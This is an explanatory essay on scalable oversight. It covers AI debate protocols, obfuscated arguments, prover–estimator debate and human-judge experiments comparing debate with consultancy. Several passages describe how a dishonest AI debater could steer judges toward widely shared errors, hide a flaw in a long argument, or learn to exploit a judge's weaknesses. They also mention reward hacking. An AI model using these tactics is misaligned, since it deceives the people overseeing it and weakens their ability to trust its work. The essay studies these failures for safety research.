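Teo (2026) looked more closely at changes over time in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo had models from Qwen 2.5, an older open family, play a game where four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from contributions but each individual gains by keeping their tokens. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less over time.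 In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size tested. Even when told that a round was the last, the largest model almost always contributed as much as before.

Teo interprets this as level-k play with a fixed level, which the model recalls from similar games instead of working out. The behaviour fits this interpretation but doesn't show what happens inside the model. Teo also cites a study in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round, so the result may not apply to current systems.

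Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked people and models to predict the outcomes of 121 mostly new board games before playing them. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5 were closer than those of the earlier o3 to the outcomes under optimal play, but further from people's predictions. They also found it harder to make GPT-5 imitate a novice than to make o3 play closer to the optimum. A simulated rater built from a very capable model might therefore catch errors that real raters would miss, and make a rating scheme look safer than it is.

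Simulated players also tend to be too similar. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, spread Teo's results around one level of reasoning but did not reproduce the human mixture of levels. Combining different models and settings worked better, raising the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. But almost none of those settings reproduced the human decline in contributions, so a simulated workforce could be as varied as a real one and still fail to predict when real workers stop checking.

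## Debate before a limited judge

Even a careful rater may be unable to tell whether a thousand-page proof or a large piece of software is correct. Debate is a training game for such cases. A second AI looks for mistakes in the first AI's work, and the human judges only the argument that follows. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as an alternative to asking people directly whether an answer is good.

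Two AIs see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win will mostly tell the truth, because its opponent earns a reward for exposing anything false. After training, a developer can use the opening answer and skip the debate.

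### Narrowing a question down

Irving and colleagues give one example in which two debaters argue about how many primes there are up to 100. The true answer is 25, but one debater, Alice, says 26. The other, Bob, asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range and picks the half with the wrong count. They repeat this until the range is small.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
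|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 and 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 and 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 98–100 |

Alice now has to say which of 98, 99 and 100 is prime, and picks 99. The judge works out that 99 is 9 × 11, and Bob wins. The counts for the two halves must always add up to the total, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The judge only adds small numbers and checks one candidate. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of a billion numbers needs about 30 rounds.

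Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how the same narrowing might work in code review. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value, then that the error comes from a single library call. The coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can check this last claim without understanding the rest of the code.

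Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They replace the human with a judge that can do only a moderate amount of computation (polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). If one AI presents an answer and its supporting evidence, this judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. In a debate, Alice wins if

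there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a statement x₂ such that … the judge accepts

Each extra round lets debate settle harder problems. If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial number of rounds is enough to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can decide any of these problems without reading the whole transcript. The number of places the judge has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

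The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Real debaters and judges both fall short of these assumptions, and the debaters' limits cause different problems from the judges'.

### What the judge has to get right

Irving and colleagues first tried the game with a small image classifier as the judge, which was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the judge chose the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time.

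On random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were scattered across many digits, but in the debates the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8, and the liar's search for winning moves exploited this limit.

A majority vote among human judges can cancel out random errors, but not a mistake that most people share, and debaters influence which final question the judges have to answer. Suppose most people get the same 5% of these questions wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 20. There is then a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will fool the judges, and training rewards the debater for finding such a question.

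Debate can therefore tolerate fairly frequent errors, as long as they don't consistently favour the dishonest side on questions the debaters can reach. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Irving has since described debate as a shortcut through a very large computation that would otherwise require people to answer every sub-question. If people are systematically wrong about the sub-questions, the full computation may give a bad answer, and a debate that faithfully reproduces its result will give the same bad answer.

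In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* ("scalable oversight" means supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided). Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, but Bob may also overwrite the judge's answers on a small share ε of questions. To win, Alice needs an argument that would survive whichever share ε of the judgements were wrong. Suppose an argument uses 1,000 judgements and ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn 10 of them. An argument that needs all 1,000 fails, but one that needs any 950 survives.

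The post doesn't specify which questions the 1% refers to. If it means 1% of a million questions that people ordinarily face, Bob can overturn 10,000 judgements, which covers every judgement in the argument, so Alice can never win. If it means 1% of the questions that come up in debates, somebody has to show that people answer 99% of those correctly. Trained debaters may steer debates towards strange questions that no study of human judgement has covered.

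### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they call obfuscated arguments, which they ran into around 2020 when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that had to contain a mistake somewhere, although neither debater knew where.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is provably not prime but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

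If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 950 steps to find it with 95% probability. An honest argument with 1,000 true steps looks almost the same. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

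The prover–estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shifts the job of finding the flaw to the prover, the AI that divides a claim into subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover can't identify a wrong probability, the estimator wins.

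In the example with one false step among 1,000, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% probability of being true. Without knowing where the flaw is, nobody could do better, so the prover has nothing to attack. These probabilities also mean that about one step is expected to be false, so the argument fails, as it should.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An honest argument with 1,000 essential steps isn't stable. An estimator could give each step a probability of 99.9%, and the prover could show only a negligible error in any one of them. The protocol therefore rejects some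 correct arguments, which its designers regard as erring on the side of safety. To defend a piece of code, the prover would need enough overlapping tests for the conclusion to survive some doubt about each test.

A July 2026 version of the proof corrects a definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem. The theorem assumes that human answers to the final questions are correct, so it addresses the debaters' limits but not the judge's. Debate also has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*; ten tests that share a bug, for example, may provide little more evidence than one.

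### Testing the game on people first

How well people judge debates is an empirical question that no theorem can settle. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers could study it without waiting for better AI, by having people play both the debaters and the judge. They suspected that debate would help a judge above some threshold of ability to overcome biases and follow reasoning that the judge could not have produced alone. Below that threshold, debaters would win by exploiting the judge's biases, and debate would amplify those biases. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

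They hoped that researchers might find or train "superjudges". They based this hope on forecasting research, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, kept doing so for years and improved with practice.

Designing a fair test of debate is difficult. The researchers must know the right answer while the judge does not, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the judge needs something to check. Human liars must not give themselves away in ways that an AI would not. In one informal game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details, because people find it hard to invent details that fast.

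Another trial, on theoretical computer science, failed differently. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. The UK AI Security Institute now lists cognitive science among its priorities for alignment research, and *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, sets out the institute's interest in the human side of the subject.

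### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, then gave 194 online workers the stories and 90 seconds to answer each question. The workers did best when they also had short extracts that the writers had picked out, and adding the writers' arguments did not help.

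The writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed several things at once and got a better result, with judges picking the right answer in 84% of debates. Judges could see only the verified quotations from the story that debaters chose to reveal, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

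For comparison, judges consulted a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges in this setup, called consultancy, were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the hidden text but had language models argue. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped both human and AI judges in this study, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

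Judges' existing beliefs matter much more for public controversies than for questions about an unfamiliar story. Irving and colleagues had worried from the start that judges would accept whatever fitted those beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. In the study, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

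Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among judges with mainstream views and among sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology. Roughly half the judges began with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, and each judge saw one debate.

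| Study | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 84% | about 50% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 judges, 38 answered correctly at first, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, and 53 answered correctly at the end. If they had all guessed the second time, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points on average. The final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. Still, judges were 9 or 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three studies, even though the debaters and questions differed.

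None of these judges came close to the 99% confidence in single steps that some of Barnes and Christiano's arguments required. Single steps should be easier to judge than whole debates, but the gap is large.

### Is one-sided advice a fair comparison?

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary feedback training, in which one AI tries to persuade a rater who can't tell whether it is right. Real assistants are usually right more than half the time, which changes how consultancy compares with debate. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges reached the right answer in 84% of consultancies where the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

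For training, though, the judge's average accuracy matters less than how much more often an AI wins by telling the truth. A truthful consultant convinced the judge 84% of the time and an untruthful one 63%, a difference of 21 percentage points. In debate, the judge sided with the truthful debater 70% of the time and the untruthful one 30%, a difference of 40 points. By this measure, debate gave an AI about twice as much incentive to be honest.

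### Better arguments or better information?

Debate may help because an opponent exposes bad arguments, or because judges learn new facts. Parrish and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, since extracts from the story helped judges and arguments did not.

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though the debates revealed only 61% as much of the text. The amount of information alone therefore doesn't explain the judges' performance. In the human consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors came from experts obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to quote the passage that a dishonest expert would leave out. But this advantage depends on quotations that nobody can fake, and many real disputes have no evidence that is so easy to check.

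Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges, so their study comes closer to testing argument alone, and its evidence is weaker. The debaters probably still mentioned facts that lay people didn't know. Results were mixed for AI judges, which probably had many of the facts already. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

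Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, provide the clearest evidence that the game used in training affects the judge's accuracy. They trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge without an opponent. In one test, the judge read one argument for each side, so the format was the same for both kinds of model. The judge was more accurate with the models trained for debate, apparently because training against an opponent had taught them to argue more informatively. However, the judge was a language model, and the debaters again had a text that it could not see.

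Irving and colleagues suggested using hidden information as a stand-in for greater intelligence, because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people. The experiments support debate fairly well when the debaters know more than the judge. They provide much less evidence about debaters who know the same facts as the judge but reason better, which is the case the complexity argument addresses.

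### Debaters trained to win

More skilful debaters could make the judge's task easier or harder. Michael and colleagues are optimistic, because 46% of the errors in their human debates occurred when the honest side missed an important argument or evidence, which a stronger debater would do less often. They also found that debate worked better with human experts than with GPT-4, while consultancy worked worse with the humans. But this trend rests on only two kinds of debater, and the humans had months of practice, which is far less than millions of rounds of training.

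The AI debaters in the studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues followed written instructions and received no training against their judges. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the worst ones a debater could find, because the debaters argued for assigned statements. A debater free to choose its claim could look for falsehoods that people are especially inclined to believe.

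Training debaters with AI judges has had mixed results. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, this training made the judge more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. This suggests that an opponent offers some protection, though neither study shows how well human judges would do.

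Panels of judges might improve accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the case first did not improve accuracy any more. But a debater trained against a panel would be rewarded for finding the errors its members share. In panels of copies of one AI model, increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

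Irving told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the encouraging evidence about current models comes from training AI systems that are still below human level in many ways. He thinks the results could change suddenly once systems pass that level.
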